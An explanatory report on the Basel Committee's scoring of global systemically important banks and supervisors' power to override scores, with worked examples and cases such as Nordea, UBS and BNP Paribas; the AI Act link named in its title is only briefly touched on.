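# Supervisory judgment in the Basel scoring of global systemically important banks, and what its use suggests for AI thresholds

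## How banks are scored and sorted into buckets

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank whose failure would damage the world financial system. Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, publishes a list of these banks. A bank on the list must fund itself with more of its shareholders' money than other banks do. The extra amount depends on a score that supervisors calculate from figures the bank reports, and that they may override in exceptional cases. The European Union's AI Act also combines a numerical threshold with discretion. Developers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation ordinarily have extra duties, and the European Commission may designate models below that amount for the same duties.

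### Why these banks hold extra capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have at stake. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything, so a bank with more capital can survive a larger loss. Capital is also expensive, and a bank left to itself tends to hold less than other people would want it to.

*Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the international banking rules that contains the scoring method, gives the reasons for making some banks hold more capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes those rules. A bank acting in its own interest ignores the harm its collapse would do to other banks, their customers and the wider economy. If lenders also expect a government to rescue the bank, they charge it too little for the risks it takes, and it takes more of them. Much of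 the harm would fall in other countries, so the Committee wanted a global minimum rather than leaving the matter to each national authority.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The Committee likens it to the loss on a loan if the borrower defaults, rather than to the probability of default. Two banks with identical reported figures therefore get identical scores, even if one of them lends carelessly. The extra capital makes failure less likely at the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

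### Who does what

The Basel Committee designs the method and runs the yearly exercise. National supervisors start collecting data from their banks in the second quarter and check it. The Committee computes the scores in August and approves the results in the autumn. In 2025 it approved them on 2 October (Basel Committee, 2025) and then passed them to the FSB. The FSB and the national authorities, in consultation with the Committee, make the final decision on which banks are on the list and in which bucket.

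Alongside the 2025 list, the Basel Committee (2025) published the sample totals and the indicators of individual banks. Anyone can use these to recompute a bank's score and compare it with the bank's assigned bucket, so outsiders can look for overrides.

The international bodies cannot make a bank hold capital. National authorities do that under their own law, and the Basel figure is a minimum that they may exceed. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026), a Financial Stability Institute paper, links the resulting differences between countries to complaints about an uneven playing field. The United States is the clearest case of a country exceeding the minimum. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks face domestic surcharges above the Basel level.

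### The thirteen indicators and the formula

The method compares each bank with a sample that represents the global banking industry. The sample includes the 75 largest banks, any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and a few that national supervisors add. Five categories each count for 20% of a bank's score.

Size has one indicator, total exposures, which counts everything on the bank's balance sheet plus commitments such as undrawn credit lines, with no discount for safe assets. Cross-jurisdictional activity has two indicators, the bank's claims on foreigners and its liabilities to them. The reasoning is that authorities find it harder to wind up a bank in many countries at once. Interconnectedness covers what the bank has lent to other financial firms, what it has borrowed from them, and the securities it has issued.

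Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere. Its four indicators are assets under custody (securities the bank looks after for clients), payments, the underwriting of new shares and bonds, and trading volume. Complexity covers features that would make a failed bank slow and costly to wind down. Its indicators are the face value of over-the-counter derivatives (contracts negotiated privately between two parties), Level 3 assets (those traded so little that the bank must largely estimate their value), and securities the bank holds for trading or might sell.

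The score for each indicator is the bank's share of the sample total, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

$$\text{indicator score} = \frac{\text{bank's amount}}{\text{sample total}} \times 10{,}000$$

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 on size. Each category score is the average of the category's indicators, except in substitutability, where custody and payments each count for a third and underwriting and trading volume each count for a sixth. The Committee gives the last two less weight because it treats them as two halves of a single function, in which underwriting brings securities to market and trading keeps the market liquid afterwards. It also caps the substitutability score at 500 points. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole point.

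### Cutoff and buckets

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. That cutoff is roughly the average score among the world's largest banks. The shares of all banks in the sample add up to 10,000 points, so a sample of exactly 75 banks would have an average score of 133 (ignoring the cap).

Above the cutoff, each band of 100 points is a bucket with its own capital requirement. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Banks can meet it only with common equity, the kind of capital that best absorbs losses. The Basel Committee fixed the bucket ranges at the end of 2012 and lists them on its web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The number of banks in each bucket in November 2026 comes from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

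| Bucket | Score | Extra capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The requirement rises by half a percentage point per bucket until the last step, where it rises by a full point. The top bucket is empty and serves as a deterrent. If a bank scored above its range, the Committee would add another bucket with a higher requirement.

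A bank that crosses the cutoff becomes a G-SIB and must hold the first 1% of the capital buffer. It must also keep a further stock of capital and debt that can absorb losses if it fails, take part in planning for its own orderly failure, and meet stricter expectations about risk management and data (FSB, 2025). Moving between buckets changes only the size of the capital buffer.

### A worked example

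This example uses an invented bank with total exposures of €2,000 billion and a fairly international business. The sample totals below are for the end of 2024 and were used for the 2025 list. The example treats them as if they already included this bank. Amounts are in billions of euros.

| Category | Indicator | Weight | Bank | Sample total | Indicator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2,000 | 112,282 | 178.1 |
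| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims | 10% | 800 | 26,525 | 301.6 |
| | Liabilities | 10% | 600 | 21,778 | 275.5 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 260 | 11,305 | 230.0 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 250 | 11,117 | 224.9 |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 340 | 20,204 | 168.3 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 4,000 | 227,864 | 175.5 |
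| | Payments | 6.67% | 70,000 | 3,448,906 | 203.0 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 200 | 9,105 | 219.7 |
| | Trading volume: fixed income | 3.33% (with the next row) | 4,853 | 242,670 | 200.0 |
| | Trading volume: equities and other | | 5,018 | 250,876 | 200.0 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 22,000 | 715,872 | 307.3 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 20 | 756 | 264.6 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 100 | 4,445 | 225.0 |

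The bank's category scores are 178.1 for size, 288.6 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 207.7 for interconnectedness, 196.1 for substitutability and 265.6 for complexity. Their average is 227.2, which rounds to 227. This puts the bank in bucket 1, three points short of bucket 2.

Now suppose the bank buys €3 billion of Level 3 assets. Its holding rises from €20 billion to €23 billion and the sample total from €756 billion to €759 billion, which raises its score on that indicator from 264.6 to 303.0. The complexity score rises to 278.4 and the overall score to 229.8, which rounds to 230 and puts the bank in bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets are €700 billion, the extra capital it must hold rises from €7 billion to €10.5 billion, an increase larger than the purchase itself.

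Other kinds of growth add far less to the score per euro. To reach 230 through the size indicator alone, the same bank would have to add about €130 billion of exposures. The sample as a whole holds only €756 billion of Level 3 assets, against €112 trillion of total exposures, so a given sum is a much larger share of the Level 3 total.

Because a bank's score is based on its shares of the sample totals, it can change even when the bank's own figures don't. Every sample total grew during 2024. Measured against the totals for the end of 2023, the invented bank's original figures give a score of about 246, well inside bucket 2. A bank with the same figures a year later would have dropped a bucket because the others grew. Exchange rates can also change scores, since all amounts are entered in euros and a stronger dollar raises the American banks' shares. Correcting one bank's data also slightly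 changes every other bank's score.

The steps between buckets also give banks a reason to lower their scores temporarily. Most of the balance-sheet figures are taken at the end of the financial year, so a bank just above a boundary can save billions in capital by shrinking the right items for a few weeks. Supervisors call this window dressing. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address it and a consultation on the scoring method, so parts of the arithmetic above may change.

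### The list of November 2026

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, using data for the end of 2025. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 lists all have the same 29 banks, so the only changes over those two years have been banks moving between buckets.

JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in bucket 4. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese-language report by 第一财经 (Yicai), lists Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China in bucket 3. The seven banks in bucket 2 are Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank, Barclays, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs and UBS. Bucket 1 has the remaining 16, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, Standard Chartered and Wells Fargo.

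Only two banks changed buckets. France's BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge rises to 2% and MUFG's falls to 1%. An increase takes effect in the second January after the list appears, while a decrease applies at once unless the national authority delays it.

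For BNP Paribas that means 1 January 2028. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that the move would also raise its required leverage ratio from 3.85% to 4.10% if its bucket stays the same in 2027 and a separate requirement set by its supervisor does not change. The leverage ratio compares capital with total exposures, without adjusting for their risk. The bank will probably not need to raise new capital for this, since its leverage ratio was already 4.44% at the end of September 2026 and its common equity was 12.91% of risk-weighted assets.

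The FSB attributed the year's bucket changes mainly to changes in the banks' own business. Complexity contributed most to the movement in scores, as it had in 2025. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because small changes can shift a bank's share of Level 3 assets. The ordinary score is only part of the calculation for BNP Paribas, because supervisors also consider a second score for G-SIBs in the European banking union.

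## What supervisors may change, and under what conditions

Supervisors can consider a second score for BNP Paribas because the Basel rules let them depart from the result of the ordinary one. The Basel Committee calls this power supervisory judgment and sets it out in paragraphs 40.20 to 40.29 of SCO40, its chapter on G-SIBs. The version described here took effect on 9 November 2021. The Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), which banks followed when reporting data for the latest list, still cite it. The Committee's October 2026 amendments targeted window dressing.

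### Adding a bank or changing its bucket

Under the Basel Committee's rules, supervisors can use judgment to add a bank to the G-SIB list even if its score is below the cutoff of 130. They can also use judgment to move a G-SIB between buckets, since the Committee assigns buckets each year based on both scores and judgment.

It is less clear whether supervisors can take a bank off the list. Under paragraph 40.20, a bank with a score above the cutoff is a G-SIB, and the only exception mentioned there is adding banks. But in the procedure for using judgment, authorities propose adjustments to a bank's score, and some of those proposals may lower its requirement. If supervisors cut a score from 135 to 125, the bank would presumably leave the list. This would matter more than a change of bucket, because the bank would also no longer face the FSB's other requirements for G-SIBs.

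National supervisors may also use judgment to add a bank to the sample, which obliges it to report the full set of data. The bank's score is then calculated from its own figures, and an ordinary score below the cutoff still leaves it off the list, so adding a bank to the sample is not an override.

### Four principles

The Committee attached four principles to this power. The first is that supervisors should override the score only in exceptional cases, which should be rare. SCO40 does not define an exceptional case or limit the number of overrides, so people can reasonably disagree about whether one override a year among 29 banks would be too many.

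Judgment, like the score, must also concern the damage a bank's failure would do, not the chance that the bank fails. A supervisor can't use it to move a bank to a higher bucket for lending recklessly or to a lower one for being unusually safe. Only global damage counts, so a bank doesn't qualify just because it matters greatly to one country.

Supervisors should not consider the quality of a country's policies or its resolution framework (the laws and institutions for winding up failed banks). Many respondents to the Basel Committee's 2011 consultation argued that a bank with a credible plan for its own winding-up should hold less extra capital. The Committee rejected this after long discussion, reasoning that countries were still building their resolution regimes and that the failure of a G-SIB would continue to pose disproportionate risks to the world economy. The FSB also called for both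 resolution regimes and extra capital, so one could not replace the other.

The Basel method gives a bank no credit for a good resolution plan, but national supervisors may still impose a higher surcharge on a bank that lacks a credible one. The Committee added that it could revisit the issue as resolution improved. Its 2022 decision on banking-union banks is hard to reconcile with the principle as it stands.

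The remaining principle requires supervisors to have well-documented information that others can verify, which should include both figures and qualitative material. A general impression that the score understates a bank's importance is not enough.

### The ancillary indicators

Some of the figures come from ancillary indicators, which banks report alongside the data for the score. These indicators aren't used to calculate the score, but supervisors may use them to support a judgment. The Basel Committee's current instructions include ten ancillary indicators.

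| Ancillary indicator | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Total liabilities | Everything it owes, excluding its own capital |
| Retail funding | Deposits from individuals and small businesses |
| Total gross revenue | Interest income plus other income |
| Total net revenue | The same, minus interest expense |
| Foreign net revenue | Net revenue of offices outside the home country |
| Cash and securities provided in securities financing transactions | Gross value handed over in repos and securities loans |
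| Cash and securities received in securities financing transactions | Gross value taken in through the same kinds of deal |
| Gross positive fair value of over-the-counter derivatives | Current value of the contracts that are in its favour |
| Gross negative fair value of over-the-counter derivatives | Current value of the contracts that are against it |
| Number of jurisdictions | Countries where it has a branch, subsidiary or other consolidated entity, including its home |

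Supervisors may consider how many countries a bank operates in, which the score leaves out. The score includes only the amount of a bank's foreign business, so two banks with €800 billion of foreign claims get the same score on that indicator even if one operates in four countries and the other in sixty. The Basel Committee explained in its 2011 consultation paper that a failed bank takes longer and more work to wind up if it operates in more countries. The Committee took no view on the quality of each country's resolution framework, and supervisors may not include it in their judgment.

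The securities financing figures cover loans of securities and repos. In a repo, one party sells securities and agrees to buy them back, which is in effect a secured loan. If a bank lends €50 billion in cash to another bank against €50 billion of bonds, the two sides nearly cancel. The Committee's 2011 description of the score counts such deals towards interconnectedness only at their net value, so this one would add almost nothing to that category. The ancillary indicators record €50 billion provided and €50 billion received, which gives supervisors a better idea of how much lending would stop if the bank failed, even when the collateral protects the lender from loss.

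Supervisors can also combine the figures, for example by dividing foreign net revenue by total net revenue to get the share of its income that a bank earns abroad. The score instead compares a bank's foreign business with that of the whole sample, so a medium-sized bank that earns nearly everything abroad may score lower in that category than a very large bank with a modest share of its business abroad.

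Total liabilities and retail funding make it possible to approximate a measure that the Committee once included in the score itself. In the 2011 draft, one of the interconnectedness indicators was the wholesale funding ratio:

$$\text{wholesale funding ratio} = \frac{\text{total liabilities} - \text{retail funding}}{\text{total liabilities}}$$

A bank with €1,500 billion of liabilities and €600 billion of retail funding has a ratio of 60%, because the other €900 billion is not retail funding. The Committee included the ratio because, during the financial crisis, runs on banks that had funded illiquid assets with short-term borrowing spread quickly to other banks.

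Some respondents mistook the wholesale funding ratio for a new liquidity requirement, and many Committee members agreed that it could confuse people because it was scaled differently from the other indicators. Other members wanted to keep it because it helped capture a bank's vulnerability to funding shocks. The Committee replaced it with securities outstanding. A supervisor who is still concerned about funding shocks can calculate something close to the old ratio and use it to support a judgment.

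None of the ten indicators has a weight or a threshold, so supervisors have no rule for how many countries, or how large a volume of repos, would justify moving a bank up a bucket. The 2011 draft of the list included the stock-market value of the bank's shares, which the current list omits.

Whether outsiders can check the evidence behind an override may depend on the bank's home country. National supervisors send the raw data to the Basel Committee's secretariat, which keeps them confidential and shares them with a small working group. The Committee requires large banks to publish only the thirteen indicators behind the score, but it noted in its 2013 rules that national authorities might also require them to publish the full breakdown in the reporting template.

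### Qualitative information

Supervisors may also rely on information that is hard to quantify. The Basel Committee's example is a major restructuring of a bank's operations. The Committee doesn't explain the example, but one likely reason for it is the age of the data. If two banks in the sample had merged in January 2026, the year-end figures behind the November 2026 list would still show them as separate banks, and each score would understate the damage that the merged bank's failure could do. If a bank had sold its investment bank that month, its score would overstate the damage that its failure could do.

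The Committee requires a thorough explanation and verifiable arguments for qualitative judgments too. A completed merger meets that standard easily, but a planned one is harder to support because the parties may change the terms or abandon it.

### From the data to the final decision

The procedure has five steps. It begins with data on every bank in the sample and commentary from its supervisors. The Committee then applies the formula mechanically and puts the banks into buckets. The relevant authorities, mainly home and host supervisors, propose adjustments to individual scores only after that. The Committee then makes recommendations to the FSB, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision.

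The score is calculated before anyone proposes an adjustment, so everyone involved knows what the score alone would have produced. An authority should challenge that result only if the change would make a material difference to the bank, such as a different capital requirement. For a bank that scores 227, an adjustment of two points would change nothing, but three points would move it into bucket 2.

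When an authority other than the home supervisor makes a proposal about a bank, it must also take into account the views of the bank's home supervisor and major host supervisors. These supervisors often meet in a college, a standing group of the supervisors responsible for one international bank. The Committee introduced this duty to avoid wasting effort on ill-prepared challenges. The consulted supervisors have no veto, and the Committee did not set a matching duty for a home supervisor that makes a proposal about its own bank.

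The burden of proof depends on who proposes the change and whether it would raise or lower the bank's requirement. A home supervisor faces closer scrutiny and needs a stronger justification when it proposes a lower requirement for its bank than when it proposes a higher one. Any other authority must meet higher standards of proof and documentation to propose raising the requirement than to propose lowering it.

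The Committee justifies the rule by saying that it sets minimum standards. A home authority that finds the minimum too low for its bank can demand more under its own law, but it needs international agreement to go lower. A host authority that wants a higher minimum is asking for a requirement that would bind another country. The rule also guards against self-interest, although the Committee doesn't give this as a reason. A home supervisor may want to spare its own bank from holding more capital, while a foreign supervisor may welcome a higher requirement for a competitor of its own banks.

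SCO40 doesn't require anyone to publish proposals or the evidence for them. The Committee asks for a transparent process, but the data it discloses relate only to the ordinary score. Outsiders can detect a successful override by recomputing scores, but they can't detect a rejected proposal this way. A small number of overrides could therefore mean that supervisors seldom propose them or that their proposals are often rejected.

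### Two proposals for one bank

The invented bank from the earlier worked example shows where proposals might fail. After buying Level 3 assets, it scores 230 and enters bucket 2 for the first time, with an extra capital requirement of €10.5 billion.

Suppose that its home supervisor proposes bucket 1. In June, six months after the date of the data, the bank sold a trading business to another bank in the sample. The business held derivatives with a face value of €6,000 billion and €8 billion of Level 3 assets. Here is the effect on the score, if nothing else changes:

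| | Year-end data | Without the business |
|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 307.3 | 223.5 |
| Level 3 assets | 303.0 | 197.6 |
| Complexity category | 278.4 | 215.4 |
| Overall score | 230 | 217 |

The proposal is material because moving the bank to bucket 1 would reduce its requirement by €3.5 billion. It concerns the damage the bank's failure would do, and other supervisors can check the sale contract and the accounts. The proposal would have broken the principles if the home supervisor had argued instead that the bank is well run or that its country could wind it up smoothly.

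A home supervisor's request for a lower requirement could still fail, because it needs a stronger justification than a request for a higher one. Other members of the Committee might doubt that the sale of one business counts as a major restructuring.

They could also point out that the ordinary timetable solves the problem, which makes the case hard to call exceptional. The increase takes effect more than a year after the list appears. By then the Committee will have scored the bank again with data that reflect the sale, and if nothing else has changed, the bank will be back in bucket 1 and will never have to hold the extra €3.5 billion.

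Now suppose a host supervisor proposes bucket 3 for the same bank, which would raise the requirement to 2.0%, or €14 billion. The bank is a leading dealer in the host country's government bonds, has very large gross repo volumes and operates in sixty countries. The host supervisor first has to take into account the views of the home supervisor and the other major hosts. If they disagree, it may still make the proposal, but it will have to persuade a Committee that wants the outcome to reflect its members' collective view.

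The proposal's weakest point is probably its focus on one country. If the bank's failure would mainly disrupt the host's own bond market, the damage is national and the proposal should fail. Even if the host can show that the disruption would spread to other markets, it still has to meet the higher standard of proof. The bank is 100 points short of bucket 3, and no formula converts repo volumes or a count of countries into points. The host would have to argue that the score misses nearly a third of the bank's importance.

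The FSB could also reject either proposal after the Committee had accepted it. The host supervisor could still apply the extra requirement to the bank's subsidiary in its own territory, but the home supervisor couldn't lower the bank's requirement without breaching the international minimum.

### How the wording changed

The power has changed little since the first draft, the Basel Committee's consultation paper of July 2011, which contained the four principles, the five steps and the asymmetric burden of proof in almost the same words as today. One of the 28 banks the Committee then expected to designate was included on the basis of its home supervisor's judgment.

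The Basel Committee issued the final rules on 4 November 2011. In a summary on Mondaq, the law firm Clayton Utz described the override as a power for exceptional circumstances, subject to international peer review. In its July 2013 revision, the Committee kept the peer review and reserved overrides for "exceptional, egregious cases". It also referred readers to the reporting template for the list of ancillary indicators, which the 2011 draft had set out in full. This makes it easier for the Committee to change the list without rewriting the rules.

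The Basel Committee (2018) then completed its first review of the method and kept the basic structure. It later moved the rules into the consolidated Basel Framework as chapter SCO40. The version in force from January 2021 differs from the 2013 text in two ways that bear on judgment. The Committee no longer mentions egregious cases or international peer review. It also bases the yearly allocation of banks to buckets on scores and judgment, whereas the corresponding 2013 paragraph mentioned only scores.

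The change to the paragraph on buckets probably made little practical difference. The burden-of-proof rules had covered proposals to raise or lower a bank's requirement since 2011, so supervisors could already challenge a bucket. The removal of the word "egregious" is harder to interpret. An egregious case is more extreme than an exceptional one, so on paper the bar is now lower. But the word came from a general introduction to the method, and the Committee left the principle about exceptional and rare cases unchanged, so it may just have been cutting a sentence that repeated that principle. The Committee also removed an explicit check when it dropped the reference to peer review, though the outcome must still be consistent with the views of the Committee as a group.

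In November 2021 the Basel Committee rewrote the clause on reviewing the method, replacing a review every three years with regular monitoring, which includes looking for unintended consequences. It did not change the paragraphs on judgment.

That clause also covers a question about Europe that the Committee had put off. In 2011 some European respondents asked it to treat the European Union as a single market, which would have made business between member states count as domestic in the score. The Committee agreed to return to the question once there was progress on matters such as common supervision, a common resolution framework and loss sharing. In 2013 it undertook to review structural changes in the European Union as they happened. By January 2021 the clause referred specifically to the European banking union, and in 2022 the Committee changed how it treats the banking union's G-SIBs.

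## Banks whose place on the list did not follow from their score

The Basel Committee expects overrides to be rare, but supervisors used judgment on the first list. The Committee states on its G-SIB web page that some published bucket allocations reflect supervisory judgment, so a bank may be in a bucket even though its score falls outside that bucket's range. It doesn't name any such banks there, so outsiders have to find them by comparing scores with buckets.

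### The two additions of 2011

The first list, of November 2011, had 29 banks from 12 countries. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the Basel Committee ranked 73 of the world's largest banks by score, using data for the end of 2009, and took the 27 highest. It then added two on the judgment of the home supervisor. In July it had expected a list of 28, with only one added by judgment.

The Reserve Bank of Australia did not name the two banks. The FSB listed all 29 alphabetically, without marking those two.

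The 2014 list is the first that outsiders can check properly, because the Basel Committee's published figures for individual banks begin with the end of 2013. In the cover note to the November 2011 rules, the Committee promised to publish the sample totals and the cutoff by November 2014. It published both a year early, in November 2013, for the end-2012 exercise, and banks in the sample could then calculate their own scores. The 2012 and 2013 lists may also contain overrides.

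In 2011 the distinction between listing a bank for its score and listing it by judgment was less clear than it is now, because the Committee had not yet fixed the cutoff at 130. It set the cutoff after seeing how the scores clustered, placing it below the 27th bank. Supervisory judgment had also helped decide which 73 banks were in the sample. Even so, the two banks added by judgment from below the cutoff made up 7% of the list of 29.

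### Telling an override from a data correction

When a bank's recalculated score does not match its bucket, supervisors may have used judgment, or the bank may have corrected its data after publishing them. The Committee calculates scores from the final data, which can differ from what the bank disclosed earlier.

The Basel Committee says such differences have typically been too small to change any bank's bucket. The rules also require a bank to publish accurate figures in the quarter after the Committee finalises the scores.

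Whether a correction could explain a mismatch depends on the indicator. The table below shows how much a single indicator would have to change to move a bank's score by 10 points. It uses the sample totals for the end of 2024 and ignores the change's small effect on the total.

| Indicator | Weight in the score | Change needed (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20% | 561 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10% | 265 |
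| Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 10,738 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 67 |
| Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 11 |

A bank is unlikely to misstate its total exposures by €561 billion, but a large bank might well reclassify €11 billion of Level 3 assets, because their values rest on estimates. A mismatch of a few points in one year is therefore weak evidence of an override. A wide gap, or one that recurs in the same direction for several years, is much harder to attribute to the data.

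### Nordea, 2014 to 2017

Nordea, a Nordic bank then based in Sweden, was on the first list and stayed there until the FSB dropped it in 2018. *What's Finnish for 'too big to fail'?* (2018), a column on the financial news site Risk.net, repeated the Basel calculation with the bank's public data and put its score below 130 in every year from 2014. The score was 118 in 2018, but according to the column it had barely changed from year to year while Nordea was on the previous four lists.

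The Basel Committee did not respond when Risk.net asked about the score, so the override is an inference. The column's other explanation was data revisions. If Nordea's score for the 2017 list was also about 118, revisions would have had to add 12 points to reach the cutoff. Given the sample totals at the time, that would have required about €455 billion more in total exposures or €9 billion more in Level 3 assets. A €9 billion revision is conceivable in one year, but it is not very plausible that revisions carried the bank over the cutoff four times in a row.

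A Basel working paper by Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, who had access to the confidential data that banks report, adds some support. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024) counts 29 or 30 G-SIBs in each exercise from the end of 2013 to the end of 2022, including "those banks designated as G-SIBs through supervisory judgement". It does not name those banks, but the wording refers to banks that were on the list because of judgment, not to G-SIBs that supervisors moved between buckets. Of the banks known to have scored below the cutoff, Nordea fits that description best.

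The same paper names banks that gained or lost G-SIB status over the period but leaves out Nordea. This would make sense if it named only banks that qualified by score. However, it also leaves out the French group BPCE, which dropped off the G-SIB list in 2017 and came back a year later, so little can be inferred from Nordea's omission.

We can only guess why supervisors would have kept Nordea on the list and why they stopped. Risk.net suggested that the Swedish supervisor, Finansinspektionen, might have asked for the designation because it thought the score understated the bank's importance. Nordea moved its headquarters to Finland in October 2018, which brought it under the European Central Bank, which may have disagreed. The timing is tight for that explanation, since the Committee calculates scores in August and the list came out in November. Nordea had also cut its exposures and its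 payments business in 2017, so the original reason for the override may no longer have applied.

Leaving the list made no difference to Nordea's capital requirement. According to BloombergQuint's *Nordea Gets Bumped Off List of Titans Without Any Capital Perks*, Sweden already imposed a systemic risk buffer of 3%, far above the G-SIB surcharge, and an equivalent buffer applied in Finland. The designation therefore put little capital at stake for the bank or its supervisor, which may also help explain why the override lasted four years.

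Samu Kurri of the Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority told Bloomberg that Nordea had the highest buffer because it was the biggest bank in the Nordic region and could have the largest impact on the financial system there. That is a good reason for a Finnish or Swedish buffer but would be a weak one for a Basel override, which has to be based on damage to the world financial system. If Finansinspektionen made a similar argument, it would have had to show that trouble in the Nordic countries would spread well beyond them.

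Even when overrides of this kind don't change a bank's capital, they give it less reason to shrink if it can't tell what else supervisors are looking at. In 2011 the Committee justified yearly updates partly as an incentive for banks to materially reduce their systemic footprint, since those that did would get a lower requirement. By Risk.net's calculation, Nordea had been under the cutoff since 2014, but it got no such reduction.

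### UBS and Credit Suisse, 2023

UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023. A Reuters report carried by Inquirer (2023) called it the first merger of two systemically important banks and said that UBS had moved up a bucket after the takeover. The merger did not raise UBS's 2023 score, which used data for the end of 2022, when the banks were still separate. The Basel Committee's sample for that date includes both.

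The official documents don't explain why UBS moved from bucket 1 to bucket 2 in 2023. The FSB's *2023 list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs)* (2023) records the move in a footnote without giving a reason. The FSB attributed that year's changes in general largely to changes in the banks' activity. The Basel Committee's statement on the exercise (2023) described final scores mapped to buckets and did not mention judgment.

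The Risk.net analysis *Post-UBS takeover, Switzerland sees biggest regional G-Sib score spike* reported that UBS's score rose by 92 points to 287 in the 2024 exercise, which was 32 points less than the combined score of UBS and Credit Suisse at the end of 2022. UBS therefore scored 195 before the merger, and the two banks' combined score was 319. If the combined score is the sum of their individual scores, Credit Suisse scored 124.

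| | Data | Score | Bucket implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS alone | End of 2022 | 195 | 1 |
| Credit Suisse alone | End of 2022 | 124 | None |
| The two combined | End of 2022 | 319 | 2 |
| UBS after the takeover | End of 2023 | 287 | 2 |

On its own score, UBS was 35 points short of bucket 2. Corrected data would have closed that gap only by adding €1.8 trillion of total exposures or €36 billion of Level 3 assets. The combined score of UBS and Credit Suisse falls in bucket 2 without assuming any error in the data. Supervisors almost certainly treated the two banks as one, either by adjusting UBS's score or by assigning the bucket directly. Both would be uses of supervisory judgment, although neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee mentioned one when announcing the result.

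This is close to the intended use of the power. The Committee's example of qualitative information is a major restructuring, and other supervisors could easily verify a completed takeover of this size. If Switzerland's supervisor made the proposal, it also had the lighter burden of proof, because it was asking for a higher requirement for its own bank.

The override brought the increase forward by a year. An increase announced in November 2023 applied from 1 January 2025. Without the override, UBS would have moved to bucket 2 on the 2024 list because of its score of 287, and the increase would have applied from 1 January 2026. For those twelve months, the difference was half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, or €500 million for every €100 billion.

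The objection that the ordinary timetable would have corrected the mistake anyway is weaker here than it was for the invented bank that sold a trading business. It was a strong objection there because that bank's score was too high, and the next exercise would have cancelled the increase in its capital requirement before it took effect. The timetable gives everyone else less protection when old data make a bank look less important than it is, because waiting for the next exercise leaves the bank with too little capital for a year.

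Credit Suisse's removal needed no judgment if its score was 124, and the FSB's statement that the bank had "moved below the threshold" agrees with that figure. A score of 124 is six points below the threshold, on data from less than three months before the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's takeover. This is odd because the authorities arranged the takeover for fear of the damage a collapse would do, and the score, though not meant to predict failure, is supposed to measure that damage. Had Credit Suisse survived on its own, there would have been a respectable case for using judgment to keep it on the list.

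### Banks in the European banking union

The clearest official statement that supervisors had used judgment came from the FSB (2022), which announced that the Basel Committee would recognise the progress of the European banking union through the existing rules, which allow adjustments by supervisory judgment. Supervisors began to calculate a parallel score for the banks concerned. On the 2022 list, BNP Paribas moved down from bucket 3 to bucket 2.

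The FSB did not say which banks benefited. Risk.net's *Handful of EU banks reap benefits from domestic exposure carve-out* found that BNP Paribas, ING and UniCredit accounted for more than three-quarters of the reduction in scores among 17 participating banks, and that only one bank saved any capital. That bank was very probably BNP Paribas, because it was the only one of the 17 to move to a lower bucket. If so, its ordinary score was at least 330.

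UniCredit may be a second case. In the footnote to the 2023 list, the FSB wrote that Bank of Communications had moved above the threshold for designation and that Credit Suisse had moved below it, but wrote only that UniCredit "is no longer designated a G-SIB". The simplest explanation for the difference is that UniCredit's ordinary score was still 130 or more and supervisors used the parallel score to remove it. If so, supervisors can use judgment to take a bank off the list, which the rules leave unclear. But the wording alone is not enough to count the case as an override.

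BNP Paribas also stayed in bucket 2 on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 lists. Each of those placements is another override if the bank's ordinary score remained at 330 or above.

### How many overrides there have been

The table puts the cases together. The last two rows are possible overrides, and the totals below leave them out unless stated otherwise.

| Bank | List | Ordinary score | Bucket implied | Bucket assigned | Direction |
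|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed banks | 2011 | Not published | Not on the list | On the list (no buckets yet) | Upward |
| Nordea | 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017 | Below 130 | None | 1 | Upward |
| BNP Paribas | 2022 | 330 or more (inferred) | 3 | 2 | Downward |
| UBS | 2023 | 195 | 1 | 2 | Upward |
| UniCredit (possible) | 2023 | 130 or more, if an override | 1 or higher | None | Downward |
| BNP Paribas (possible) | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 330 or more, if an override | 3 | 2 | Downward |

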